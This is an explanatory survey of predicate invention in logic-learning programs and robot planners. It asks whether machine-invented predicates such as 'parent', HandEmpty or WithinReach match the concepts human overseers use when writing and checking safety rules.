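# Do machine-invented predicates match the concepts of human overseers?

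## What is an invented predicate, and what would count as a match with a human concept?

A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is red", "is the mother of" or "lies on top of", that is true or false of given objects in a given state of the world. Programs that learn logical rules and robots that plan several steps ahead use a vocabulary of predicates that a person has usually written for them. In predicate invention, the program adds its own predicates to this vocabulary to make rules shorter or plans quicker to find. Researchers have worked on this since the late 1980s.

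Such a predicate need not mean anything to people. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for giving an AI system symbols. People and machines need a common language, and a machine may reason better with abstractions of its own making. Predicate invention serves the machine's own reasoning. Problems arise when people want to use the invented predicates as a common language. Overseers have the most reason to want this, because they write, read or check the rules an AI system must follow. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues that people's values depend on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation, so a machine must share those concepts before it can share the values. The paper analyses a machine that infers a person's goals from behaviour,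 and shows that ignoring a difference in concepts can lead the machine to systematically wrong conclusions about those goals.

### A robot, two blocks and a table

A robot arm might be at a table where block b1 sits on block b2. The robot's raw description of the scene is a list of numbers giving the position of each block, the position of the gripper, and how far the gripper is open. Predicates turn those numbers into statements that are true or false. Here, On(b1, b2) and OnTable(b2) are true, while On(b2, b1) and Holding(robot, b1) are false. The number of objects a predicate takes is its arity, so OnTable has arity 1, while On and Holding have arity 2. A predicate with particular objects filled in, such as On(b1, b2), is a ground atom.

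The extension of a predicate is the set of cases in which it is true. In this state, the extension of On is a single pair, (b1, b2). Over all the states the robot could meet, the extension is far too large to list, so people can only compare two predicates on a sample of it.

The link between the symbol On and the numbers is called its grounding, and the software that decides whether On is true or false is called the classifier. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) defines a predicate as a list of object types plus a classifier, which is a function that takes a state and the right number of objects and returns true or false. A classifier for On might check that the centres of the two blocks line up to within a centimetre and that the underside of one is level with the top of the other. A neural network could do the same job from a camera image,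 but it would contain no test that anyone can read.

Collect every ground atom that is true and drop everything else, and the result is the abstract state. If the vocabulary also has HandEmpty and NothingAbove, the scene becomes

On(b1, b2), OnTable(b2), HandEmpty(robot), NothingAbove(b1).

The abstract state omits b2's exact position on the table and the gripper's angle. The planner searches over these short lists of atoms using operators, which describe actions. An operator has preconditions (atoms that must be true before the action), add effects (atoms it makes true) and delete effects (atoms it makes false). Lifting b1 off b2 requires On(b1, b2), HandEmpty(robot) and NothingAbove(b1). It deletes On(b1, b2) and HandEmpty(robot), and it adds Holding(robot, b1) and NothingAbove(b2). If s is the current abstract state, the next one is (s − delete effects) ∪ add effects, so atoms that the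 operator neither adds nor deletes stay as they were.

In the block-stacking task of Silver and colleagues, people supplied only the goal predicates, On and OnTable, which state what the task should achieve. These are enough to describe a finished tower but nearly useless for planning how to build one, because they don't express that a gripper must pick up a block before stacking it. The program invented four more predicates, labelled P1 to P4, which Silver and colleagues interpreted as Holding, NotHolding, HandEmpty and NothingAbove.

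### The parent example

The standard textbook case comes from families, and from inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules from examples and background facts. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, use it to introduce the subject. A program knows who is whose mother and who is whose father. It also has examples of grandparents, and it must learn a rule for them. Without invention it needs four clauses, one for each combination. The clause for a mother's mother is

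```
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), mother(C,B)
```

which means that A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of some C, and C is the mother of B. The other three clauses have "father" in place of the first "mother", the second or both.

With invention it can get by on three. One clause defines grandparents through a new predicate, inv:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,B)
```

The other two define inv itself. By the clause inv(A,B) ← mother(A,B), it is true of every mother and her child, and the last clause does the same for fathers.

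The first program contains twelve atoms and the second contains seven. That saving matters because the cost of an ILP search often grows with the size of the smallest solution. (How the search arrives at the shorter program is a subject for the next section.)

Any English speaker can see that inv means "parent", but the program doesn't contain that word. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that invented symbols come with placeholder names like this one. Under the formal definition that Cropper and Morel adopt, a learned program contains an invented predicate if it uses a predicate symbol that appears in neither the background facts nor the examples, regardless of the symbol's name or meaning.

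On the facts the program has, inv matches the concept of a parent perfectly. Whether it does so elsewhere depends on who uses the word. A school that asks for a parent's signature may well accept a stepmother or an adoptive father, but inv covers them only if the database lists them under mother or father. ILP programs also usually make the closed-world assumption, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain as treating anything not explicitly true as false. Under this assumption, inv does not cover a man whose name is missing from the records, even if he has children.

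### Four senses of match

"This predicate is really Holding" can mean several things. The weakest is that the predicate and the human concept have the same truth values on the data people have looked at. Suppose the two blocks are 5 cm cubes, the arm carries blocks 20 cm above the table, and the robot records a state after each finished action. A predicate that is true when a block's underside is more than 10 cm up will agree with Holding in every recorded state. But in a tower of four such blocks, the top block's underside is 15 cm up, so the predicate is true of that block even though the arm isn't holding it.

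The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised an extreme version of this. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* defines an object as "grue" if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or blue and nobody has. A thousand observed green emeralds fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two generalisations predict different colours for the next emerald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman concluded that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, roughly those that carry over to new cases, from non-projectible ones. That distinction has to come from something other than the data, such as a preference for simple definitions.

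This complicates the usual way of scoring learned concepts, which is to count how often they agree with human labels. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call such a score insufficient, partly because it can fail to detect when information about one concept leaks into another, supposedly unrelated concept.

A stronger claim is that the truth values agree in new situations too. Even then, the machine may use the predicate differently in its reasoning from how a person uses the concept. Silver and colleagues report an example from a task called PickPlace1D, in which a robot moves blocks along a line onto target regions. Their program invented a predicate that is true of a block when it is not on any target. The program built this from Covers, a predicate people had supplied, and ordinary logical symbols, so in any state it matches the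 human concept as closely as Covers allows. But the planner uses it as a precondition for picking up a block. An overseer who takes preconditions literally would conclude that the robot cannot pick up a block that is already on a target, when in fact it can. The precondition works because moving such a block is pointless in these tasks, and leaving the option out makes the search smaller.

A predicate matches the role of a human concept if it supports the same inferences and figures in the same expectations about actions. It can do this and still have a misleading name. Researchers who work with block-stacking tasks write Clear(b1) for "nothing is on top of b1". A newcomer could fairly take it to mean that b1 is transparent, or that there is free space all around it, and would then write bad rules even though the predicate itself is sound. Marconato and colleagues include this dependence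 on the reader in their definition of interpretability, which they treat as successful communication between a machine and one specific person. For example, the word "intraepithelial" is essential to a doctor but gibberish to the doctor's patient. Marconato and colleagues also warn that a concept with a familiar name may have a meaning incompatible with the one its user gives that name.

An invented predicate can be given a good name even if it doesn't match a human concept in any other way. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes a 1976 critique in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such a name a "wishful mnemonic". He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has begged the question, and advised calling it G0034 instead to see whether anybody could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. The machine already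 gives an invented predicate a label that, like G0034, implies no meaning, so the risk of begging the question arises when somebody renames it.

### One safety rule, and what it rests on

A safety specification is a formal statement of what a system must never do or must always keep true. Take "never move while a person is within reach". In temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, it comes out as

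always not (Moving(robot) and WithinReach(person, robot)).

A runtime monitor can evaluate this formula at every time step and raise an alert when it fails. A planner can discard any plan that would violate it. With a model of the robot's controller, an engineer may be able to prove that the robot never moves when WithinReach is true. These results all concern the symbol WithinReach. Suppose the classifier behind it measures the distance from the robot's base to the person's torso and returns true below 1.2 metres. A person stands 1.4 metres away and leans in to pick up a dropped screw, and the robot moves. WithinReach is false, so the monitor raises no alert and the proof is still valid.

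In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that a camera-based system needs an extra classifier or a handcrafted detector to evaluate a phrase like "the robot is near the obstacle", and that each of these brings its own brittleness and calibration errors. They instead define a predicate as true when the current image, encoded as a vector, lies within a threshold distance of the nearest reference image. In one of their worked examples, the specification is that an object must always remain ungrasped. Over four time steps the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409, so the monitor correctly flags a violation at the last step. With a threshold of 0.43, the same formula on the same images would have passed. Kapoor and colleagues calibrate their thresholds on data for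 this reason, but the example shows that a safety verdict can depend heavily on a number that does not appear in the English specification.

Failing to detect an object is worse than misjudging a distance. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) have people write the safety rules and name the predicates, because they argue that the responsible institution must make the normative decision. The machine learns only the groundings, such as what counts as holding scissors close to a person. This is more cautious than predicate invention, but the system depends on a separate object detector, and the rules can't take into account an object the detector misses. If a system using WithinReach missed a person in the same way, it would have no atom for that person, and under a closed-world reading this would mean that nobody was there.

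A safety rule relies above all on agreement in new situations, because it is meant to hold in cases nobody has checked. Agreement on past data is only evidence of that. The predicate's name must also convey what its classifier detects, since the overseer writes the rule based on the word "reach", not the classifier's code. The predicate's role in the planner's operators matters once the robot checks plans in advance. If no operator lists WithinReach among its effects, the planner will treat it as unchanged even as the arm swings towards somebody.

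If WithinReach is true too often, the robot is slow, but if it is false at the wrong moment, the robot can injure someone. An overseer could therefore accept a rather poor match, provided all the errors were on the cautious side. This is hard to show, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a basic reason: learned perception modules come without specifications, so nobody can check their outputs against a statement of what they should be.

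### Opaque, spurious and brittle

Predicates can fail to match human concepts in different ways, which people often lump together as "uninterpretable". A predicate is opaque when people cannot say what it means. For example, a classifier might return true when 0.7 times a block's height minus 1.3 times the gripper opening is below 0.41. It may be completely reliable and work very well for a planner, but no overseer would know when to put it in a rule. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), traditional methods of predicate invention have often produced predicates without a clear interpretation. Asking a language model for a name does not necessarily help, because the name can make a predicate seem clear while it remains opaque. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested specifically for the danger that the model would give fluent names to statistical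 patterns that match no concept people recognise.

A spurious predicate tracks something else that occurred with the concept in training. Suppose everyone near the robot during data collection wore an orange vest, and nobody farther away did. A classifier for WithinReach could then learn to detect orange. It would score perfectly on the recorded data, and its meaning would be easy to state once somebody looked, but it would miss a visitor in a grey jacket who came within reach.

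A brittle predicate is about the right thing, but its truth value flips under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a shadow or a few extra tools on the bench. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say that robot systems that classify by prompting a large pre-trained model at test time can be brittle in cluttered or unfamiliar scenes.

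Spurious and brittle predicates are easy to confuse because both seem to work in training and then fail, but their errors follow different patterns. The vest explains nearly all of the vest detector's mistakes: the value turns true when the visitor puts one on, and stays true when the visitor walks to the far wall. A brittle classifier's value mostly follows distance, and its mistakes are scattered over lighting, clutter and camera angle. More varied training images might well fix the brittle classifier, but they won't help the vest detector unless some of them show people near the robot without a vest, or people far away with one on.

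## How do logic-learning programs invent predicates?

Besides its background facts, an ILP system gets positive and negative examples of the relation it should learn. For grandparent, a positive example is a grandparent paired with a grandchild, and a negative example might be a pair of cousins. The system searches for a set of clauses that, together with the background facts, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In each clause, the atom to the left of the arrow (the head) is true whenever all the atoms to the right (the body) are true.

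There are infinitely many sets of clauses, so every system restricts the search, for instance by capping the number of variables in a clause. Inventing predicates makes the search larger. Cropper and Dumančić repeat three questions that Stefan Kramer raised in 1995: when should a system invent a predicate, how many arguments should it have, and how should we judge whether it is worth keeping? A common test has been whether the predicate makes the program shorter. This test goes back at least to Duce, a system that Stephen Muggleton described in 1987.

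### Inverse resolution

Muggleton and Wray Buntine proposed one of the first methods in 1988. Resolution is a rule of proof that combines two clauses by cancelling an atom found in the body of one and the head of the other. From

```
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), parent(C,B)
parent(C,B) ← father(C,B)
```

it derives grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), father(C,B), and the parent atom disappears. Inverse resolution goes the other way. It takes the derived clause and reconstructs clauses that could have produced it, which means putting back an atom that has vanished. That atom can have a new predicate symbol.

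Start with the four-clause program for grandparent, which has twelve atoms. Two of its clauses begin with mother(A,C) and differ only in what follows, so a single clause and a new predicate can replace them:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), inv(C,B)
```

Two more clauses define inv as "mother or father". Together the three new clauses have seven atoms, one more than the two clauses they replace, so the program grows from twelve atoms to thirteen. It gets shorter only when inv is reused. Using inv to merge the two clauses whose bodies begin with father(A,C) reduces the program to ten atoms. The two remaining grandparent clauses differ only in their first body atom, so inv can merge them too, into grandparent(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,B), which leaves the program with seven atoms.

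Many pairs of clauses have something in common, and most of the predicates one could create this way are never reused. Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016), in *Theory reconstruction*, say such methods tend to generate too many predicates, many of them useless. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, point out that it was also unclear how many arguments a new predicate should have and in what order. In the example, inv(B,C) would have worked as well as inv(C,B), but one means "is a child of" and the other means "is a parent of". Popular ILP systems of the 1990s, such as FOIL and Progol, did not use predicate invention.

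### The same concept, kept or dropped

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, wrote out four family relations with and without an invented predicate for "parent". Counting the clauses and atoms in their programs gives:

| Relation | Clauses without invention | Clauses with invention | Atoms without invention | Atoms with invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
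| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 32 | 8 |

A great-grandparent is three steps up the family tree, and each step can go through a mother or a father. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses of four atoms each. With the invented predicate, whose two defining clauses stay the same, one clause covers all eight routes:

```
greatgrandparent(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,D), inv(D,B)
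```

For n steps, the program without invention has 2ⁿ clauses and (n + 1) × 2ⁿ atoms, while the program with invention has three clauses and n + 5 atoms. For five generations (n = 5), the program without invention has 192 atoms and the one with invention has 10.

For grandfather, one of the two steps must go through a father, so there are only two routes, and inventing "parent" makes the program longer. A system that minimises program size would therefore invent "parent" for grandparent but not for grandfather, even though the human concept is the same in both tasks.

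The saving doesn't depend on what the background predicates mean, either. For a trial with human participants, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as fictitious chemistry, with two reactions called q1 and q2 in place of mother and father. A predicate for "q1 or q2" would save the same five atoms, and it would still save them if q1 meant "is taller than" and q2 meant "owes money to", although nobody has a concept for that combination.

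### Metagol and its templates

Interest in predicate invention revived in the 2010s with Metagol, a system that restricts the search with templates called metarules. The best-known metarule is the chain:

```
P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B)
```

P, Q and R stand for predicates that Metagol has to fill in. Suppose the task is to drop the first three elements of a list, and the background has only tail(A,B), which is true when B is A without its first element. An example turns [a,b,c,d] into [d]. Metagol can put tail in place of Q, which leaves [b,c,d], but then it needs a predicate R that turns [b,c,d] into [d], and the background has none. So it makes up a symbol and applies the chain again to define it:

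```
f(A,B) ← tail(A,C), inv1(C,B)
inv1(A,B) ← tail(A,C), tail(C,B)
```

The new predicate, inv1, means "drop the first two elements", which is easy enough to understand. Metagol invents it because the chain metarule allows only two atoms in the body of a clause. The resulting program has six atoms, while a single clause with three calls to tail would need only four.

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes a system that requires exactly two atoms in the body of every clause. When a predicate needs three clauses, the paper moves two of them into a new auxiliary predicate. For example, if a close relative is a parent, a child or a sibling, the auxiliary predicate could be "child or sibling", but "parent or sibling" would work just as well. An overseer who found either one in a learned program might look for a reason behind the grouping, though there would be none.

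Metarules settled Kramer's question about arguments, since the template fixes their number and order. But a user has to supply the templates, and Cropper and Morel note that Metagol cannot learn any solution if the set is insufficient.

### POPPI: searching for the shortest program

Cropper and Morel's own system, POPPI, needs no metarules, and users don't have to specify how many arguments a new predicate should have. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules for which combinations of choices are allowed and a general-purpose solver finds combinations that follow them. Here the choices are the atoms of a candidate program. If the user allows at most n clauses, POPPI may add up to n − 1 new predicates, each with any number of arguments up to a set maximum. Each new predicate must appear in the head of at least one clause, which defines it, and in the body of at least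 one clause, which uses it.

POPPI then repeatedly generates a candidate program, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into a constraint on later candidates. If the candidate implies a negative example, POPPI rules out every more general program, since those would imply it too. If the candidate misses a positive example, POPPI rules out the more specific programs. It tries longer programs only after exhausting the shorter ones, so the first solution it finds is the shortest. Cropper and Morel define invention as useful when it gives a solution with fewer atoms.

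In one experiment, a robot on a grid had to learn to move right k times, given only a predicate for moving right once. For k = 16, POPPI could learn a program of two clauses. One defines a new predicate, inv1, as four moves to the right, and the other applies inv1 four times. The program has ten atoms, against seventeen for a single clause with sixteen moves. Metagol solved the same task by doubling, with invented predicates for two, four and eight moves to the right. So the two systems invented different predicates from the same examples and background knowledge.

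Even a strict preference for the shortest program doesn't always determine which predicate is invented. Cropper and Morel also set the task with k = 12. Three repetitions of "right four times" and four repetitions of "right three times" both take nine atoms, and no program is shorter, so which predicate the robot gets depends on the order in which the solver tries them. An overseer who had written a rule about "right four times" could find after retraining that the predicate no longer existed, although the robot behaved the same.

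Invention also takes extra time when a task doesn't need it. On a puzzle about finding duplicates in a list, POPPI took 91 seconds on average, while the version without invention took 48.

### Inventing predicates to compress data

The methods above invent predicates while learning some particular relation. Auto-encoding logic programs have no target relation, only a database to compress. Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Relational Representations with Auto-encoding Logic Programs*, adapted the idea from neural networks. An encoder E, which is a set of clauses, translates the database KB into facts about invented predicates, and a decoder D translates these back. The aim is to minimise

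loss = |D(E(KB)) Δ KB|,

which counts the facts that went missing on the way plus the false ones that appeared. An encoder that merely copied each predicate under a new name would have no loss at all, so the method also limits how many facts the invented predicates may have on average.

One of the paper's examples is latent1(X,Y), which is true when X is the mother or the father of Y. This is the parent relation again, and this time no one had asked about grandparents. By itself it loses the difference between mothers and fathers, so the decoder needs a second predicate to restore it, as in

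```
mother(X,Y) ← latent1(X,Y), latent2(X)
```

Any property that separates the mothers from the fathers in this database would satisfy the loss, so latent2 need not mean "female", even though a person would expect it to. If all the mothers in the database were doctors and none of the fathers were, "is a doctor" would reconstruct the data perfectly, but this spurious predicate would fail on a father who was a doctor.

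The search similarly treats predicates as interchangeable if they are true of exactly the same people or things in the database. It lists all possible encoder clauses up to a certain length, then keeps only one predicate from each matching group. This is sensible for compression, because the others add no information about the data. But two human concepts can easily apply to the same things in a small database and to different things once more data is added, and the method does not favor the one that people would have chosen.

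Dumančić and colleagues judged the invented predicates by whether they helped another program learn. On a database of academic publications, where the task includes recognising that two entries are the same paper, a standard measure of accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.68. On three other databases it rose by 0.09 to about 0.18. The gains are substantial, but the experiments did not test whether anyone could say what the predicates meant.

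### When does compression arrive at a human concept?

Some predicates invented by programs that work on lists are easy for people to recognise. Cropper and Dumančić describe a task called droplasts, in which a program must learn to remove the last letter of every word in a list, so that [alice, bob, carol] becomes [alic, bo, caro]. A version of Metagol learned to do this with two clauses. The first uses map to apply an invented predicate, droplasts1, to each word in the list. The second defines droplasts1, which reverses a word, removes the first letter and reverses it back. A programmer would recognise this as "drop the last element". In a harder task, which also removes the last word of the list, the system used the equivalent predicate twice, once on the letters of each word and once on the list of words.

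The match is good partly because people had already supplied map, which needs a predicate that handles one word at a time. A programmer would divide the problem at the same point. But droplasts1 fails on an empty word, which has no first letter to remove, whereas a programmer might well have decided to leave empty words unchanged.

Given zero and the successor relation, Metagol can learn "even" by inventing a predicate called even_1, which means "odd". *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) also uses "even" to illustrate predicate invention, but its invented predicate is succ2, which means "two more than". If both programs state the base case as the fact even(0), each has seven atoms. A program without an invented predicate needs only five atoms to state that zero is even and that the successor of the successor of an even number is even. A system that prefers the smallest program should therefore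 invent neither predicate. "Odd" is a familiar human concept, but Metagol invents it because of the shape of its templates.

Compression seems most likely to produce a human concept when the background already consists of human concepts and the new concept is useful in several places. Connect Four may be an example. Cropper and Dumančić note that the game's standard rules define a line in terms of rows, columns and diagonals, and that inventing these concepts would let a program learn a much shorter set of rules. At the time of their later review, no system could do this well. It is hard to say how common good matches are, because researchers chose "parent" and droplasts1 to explain the subject, and they would naturally choose readable examples.

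Size may also be a poor criterion for a more basic reason. Cropper and Dumančić, following Pedro Domingos, distinguish two versions of Occam's razor. The first, which is hardly controversial, prefers the simpler of two hypotheses that do equally well on new cases. The second says that the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the training data equally well will probably do better on new cases. Most ILP systems rely on the second version, which Domingos argued is false if taken literally. If a short program may not even predict well, its length is weak evidence that its predicates will agree with human concepts in new situations.

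### Which inventions to keep

A system that learns many tasks in a row can store the predicates it invents and reuse them. Metagol_DF, from 2014, did this with 17 string-editing tasks. It solved the easy ones first and added each solution to its background knowledge, along with the invented predicates inside it. Later programs built on earlier ones, several layers deep, and the system solved three tasks that it could not solve in isolation.

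The earlier system kept every program it learned, but as Cropper and colleagues explain, too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse. Its successor, Forgetgol, therefore removes learned programs as well as adding them. Another system, Knorf, shrinks the whole store by revising old inventions and introducing new ones, and can cut the number of atoms by half or more. Researchers evaluated both by how well the system learned afterwards. A rewrite like Knorf's could undo much of an overseer's work in figuring out what the stored predicates mean, even if every program still gives the same answers.

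### What has changed since 2025

Recent work has mostly reduced what users have to supply. *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) presents Poker, a system in the same family as Metagol. Poker's templates are general enough to cover a whole class of programs, so users don't have to design new ones for each task. Poker also generates extra positive and negative examples and labels them itself, consistently with the examples people have labelled. This helps it learn, but because the system produces these labels itself, they give it no new information about how people would classify doubtful cases.

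Older systems also handled numbers poorly. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) divides the work between an ILP system, PyGol, and a solver, Z3. In tasks about influence spreading through a network, PyGol invents reach2, which is true when one node can be reached from another in two steps. Z3 finds the score above which a node counts as influential. Without invention, the systems failed on everything beyond the simplest task, and invention alone gave them the right structure but poor predictions. An overseer can quickly understand reach2, but would have to check the threshold separately.

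Language models can now propose the predicates too, as in *ADVENT* (2026), where Prolog then tests them on examples.

In *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026) describe a system in which a teacher, rather than the program, decides which predicate to learn next. The system starts with no background knowledge and a small, fixed set of clause shapes. The teacher provides positive and negative examples of each predicate, in an order modelled on primary school. After learning to count, the system learns transfer_one, which moves one unit from the second number of a pair to the first. It then learns addition as repeated use of transfer_one until the second number is zero, so (2, 3) becomes (3, 2), then (4, 1), then (5, 0).

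A person chose the name and purpose of every predicate in the resulting library, although some, such as equal_first_first_to_first_second, are hardly everyday concepts. Magiera and colleagues present the work as a step towards machines that build up their own concepts. Under Cropper and Morel's definition, though, a predicate that already appears in the examples is not an invention. The system works out how to define "add", but the teacher decided that the predicate should exist and which cases it should cover.

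## Which predicates does a planning robot invent when it searches for useful ones?

A logic-learning program usually keeps an invented predicate because it shortens the program it is learning. A planning robot instead needs predicates to work out whether a sequence of actions will succeed before carrying it out. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) proved in *From Skills to Symbols* that this need determines which symbols the robot must have.

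The robot has a set of skills, such as opening a door or picking up a bottle. Each skill has an initiation set, which contains every state in which the robot can start it. Suppose the robot is in one of a set of states Z and plans to run skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be sure of starting skill 1 only if Z lies entirely inside that skill's initiation set. Running skill 1 leaves the robot in one of a new set of states, called the image of Z. The plan is reliable if this image lies entirely inside the initiation set of skill 2, and longer plans repeat the check at every step. A vocabulary that can express each initiation set and compute each image is therefore enough to judge any plan. It is also necessary, because any other correct test would have to make the same comparisons.

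The symbols a robot needs therefore depend on its skills. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot moving around a room. If its skills take it to the middle of a wall, it needs symbols like AtLeftWall. If they make it follow the wall until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols like LowerLeftCorner, even though the room is the same. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, had already pointed out that adding new skills must result in a new representation. An overseer might have to check the symbols again after every update that teaches the robot a new skill.

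The theorem is about whether a robot can carry out a plan, but an overseer also cares whether the robot should carry it out. If all the robot's skills run just as well with a person standing beside it, no initiation set depends on where people are, so planning does not require a symbol like WithinReach.

### A robot, a bottle and a cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory on a two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch. The switch controlled a light in the cupboard so bright that it stopped the robot from seeing anything inside. The robot executed skills 167 times and learned its own symbols from depth images, its position and its joint angles. It could then plan in about 5 milliseconds how to move the bottle between the cupboard and the cooler.

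Most of the symbols, such as "at the cooler", "cupboard open" and "switch up", were easy to interpret once the researchers had drawn pictures of the states they covered. But the symbol for "not holding anything" described a position of the arms. The robot folded its arms away at the end of every skill unless it was carrying something, so in the data its arms were folded exactly when it held nothing. An empty-handed robot with its arm raised would not satisfy the symbol.

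The robot also had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The bottle could only be in the cooler, in the gripper or in the cupboard, so the operator for taking it out of the cupboard required that it was in neither of the other two places. This fails if somebody takes the bottle home, because the planner would still have the robot fetch it from the cupboard. A compression error in one recording also led the robot to learn that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch about 4% of the time.

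Konidaris and colleagues also tested their program on a computer game in which the player could climb down the top ladder only from its top. The program learned instead that the player had to be high up on the screen. The two conditions agree everywhere the player can go, because the top of the ladder is the only open space at that height. But the learned condition also covers positions inside solid concrete, and the program produced operators for climbing down from there. These were harmless in the game, but the learned condition would be wrong if someone rebuilt the level with other open space at that height.

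*Learning Portable Representations* criticises the framework for tying its symbols to the current task. "Cupboard open" means that one particular cupboard is open, and the robot would have to learn the symbol again for the next one. An overseer would want a single predicate for all cupboards. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a method that reverses the framework's order of learning. It first learns symbols from demonstrations and then uses them to learn the skills.

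### Planning at two levels

Silver and colleagues, whose block-stacking robot appeared in the first section, use predicates to guide detailed planning rather than to replace it. Their method, bilevel planning, runs one search inside another. The outer search uses operators to find an abstract plan, such as "pick up b1, then stack it on b2". The inner search tries to turn that plan into exact movements. For each step, a small neural network called a sampler proposes the missing numbers, such as the coordinates of the grip, and a model of the world computes the result. If the result matches the abstract state predicted by the operator, the inner search moves to the next step. Otherwise it tries other numbers, and after enough failures it goes back a step. When it has no options left, the outer search supplies another abstract plan.

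A bad abstract plan therefore only wastes time, because the inner search rejects it. The predicates can leave out a lot of detail as long as planning is fast, but with too few of them planning can become impractically slow, as Wang and colleagues also note.

The program builds its candidate predicates from a small grammar, and each one has a cost that reflects its complexity:

- The goal predicates, which people supply, cost nothing.
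- A threshold on a single feature of an object, such as "size ≤ 0.5", costs nothing if the threshold is at the midpoint of the range seen in the data. It costs 1 at a quarter or three quarters of the range, 2 at the odd eighths, and so on.
- Putting "not" in front of a predicate adds 1.
- Putting "for all" in front adds 1, and negating the result adds another 1.

For example, NothingAbove(y) is defined as "for all x, not On(x, y)", which has a penalty of 2. The program lists 200 candidates, lowest penalty first, and then looks for a good subset.

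### Scoring predicates by planning time

Ideally, the program would measure how long planning takes with each possible set of predicates. This would mean training new samplers and running the full planner every time, so Silver and colleagues estimate the planning time instead. For each training task they have a demonstration, which is a nearly optimal solution. The program runs only the outer search on the task and estimates the chance that the inner search could carry out each abstract plan it finds:

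chance = (1 − ε) × ε^|n − n*|

Here n is the number of actions in the abstract plan, n* is the number in the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. The chance is 99.999% if n and n* are equal, and about 0.001% if they differ by one. The reasoning is that an abstract plan shorter than a nearly optimal solution has probably left out something necessary, while a longer one may take the planner a long time to reach.

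The estimated time for an abstract plan is the number of nodes the outer search has created, plus 1,000 for the inner search. If no plan works, the penalty is 100,000. Suppose the program considers just one abstract plan, which it found after creating 50 nodes. If the length is right, the expected time is

0.99999 × 1,050 + 0.00001 × 100,000 ≈ 1,051.

If the plan is one action too short, the expected time is nearly 100,000. The score of a set of predicates Ψ is the average over all demonstrations D:

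J(Ψ) = (1/|D|) × Σ estimated planning time for each demonstration in D

The search is a hill climb. It starts with the goal predicates, adds whichever candidate lowers the score most, and repeats until no candidate lowers it further. A small penalty for complexity keeps out predicates that make no difference.

Nothing in this score rewards a match with human concepts. It uses the length of each demonstration and ignores what happens in it. People do influence the result in other ways, however. They choose the features, such as dirtiness or size, as well as the object types and the goal predicates. Silver and colleagues also produced the demonstrations with a planner that used hand-written predicates. The candidates are therefore made of fairly human material to begin with, which probably explains a good deal of their readability. (Neural predicates, which come later, start from much less.)

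### Building a tower

In one block-stacking task, b1 has to go on b2 and b2 on b3, but b4 starts on top of b2. With only the predicates On and OnTable, the planner's first plan is to stack b2 on b3 and then b1 on b2, without picking up either block. This plan is much shorter than the demonstration, so it scores very poorly.

The hill climb first adds Holding, and abstract plans now pick up each block before stacking it. But they still take b2 out from under b4. Adding NothingAbove makes the planner move b4 first, but the planner then picks up b2 while the gripper is still holding b4. Adding HandEmpty prevents this, and planning succeeds.

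A person writing the vocabulary by hand would probably add the same three predicates for the same reasons. This is close to the best case for a match between machine and human concepts, because a gripper can't hold two blocks or pull one out from under another, people already have words for these constraints, and a planner that ignores them produces plans that fail. The finished vocabulary also has NotHolding, which lets an operator require that the gripper is not holding a particular block.

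The definitions match human concepts less well than the names suggest. HandEmpty means that the robot's fingers are more than half open. Holding means that the block's height is above 0.875, regardless of the gripper's state. This is an actual example of the height test from the first section, and it would also wrongly count a block high in a tall tower as held. In the two harder environments, the same method defined the equivalent predicates properly, using a feature that records whether the robot is holding the object.

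### How well the predicates work

Silver and colleagues tested the robot in four simulated environments. Besides block stacking and PickPlace1D, they used Painting, in which the robot washes, dries and paints widgets and puts them in a box or on a shelf, and Tools, in which it fastens screws, nails and bolts. The robot learned from 50 to 200 demonstrations. The results are averages over ten random seeds, with 50 new tasks for each seed and ten seconds to plan each task.

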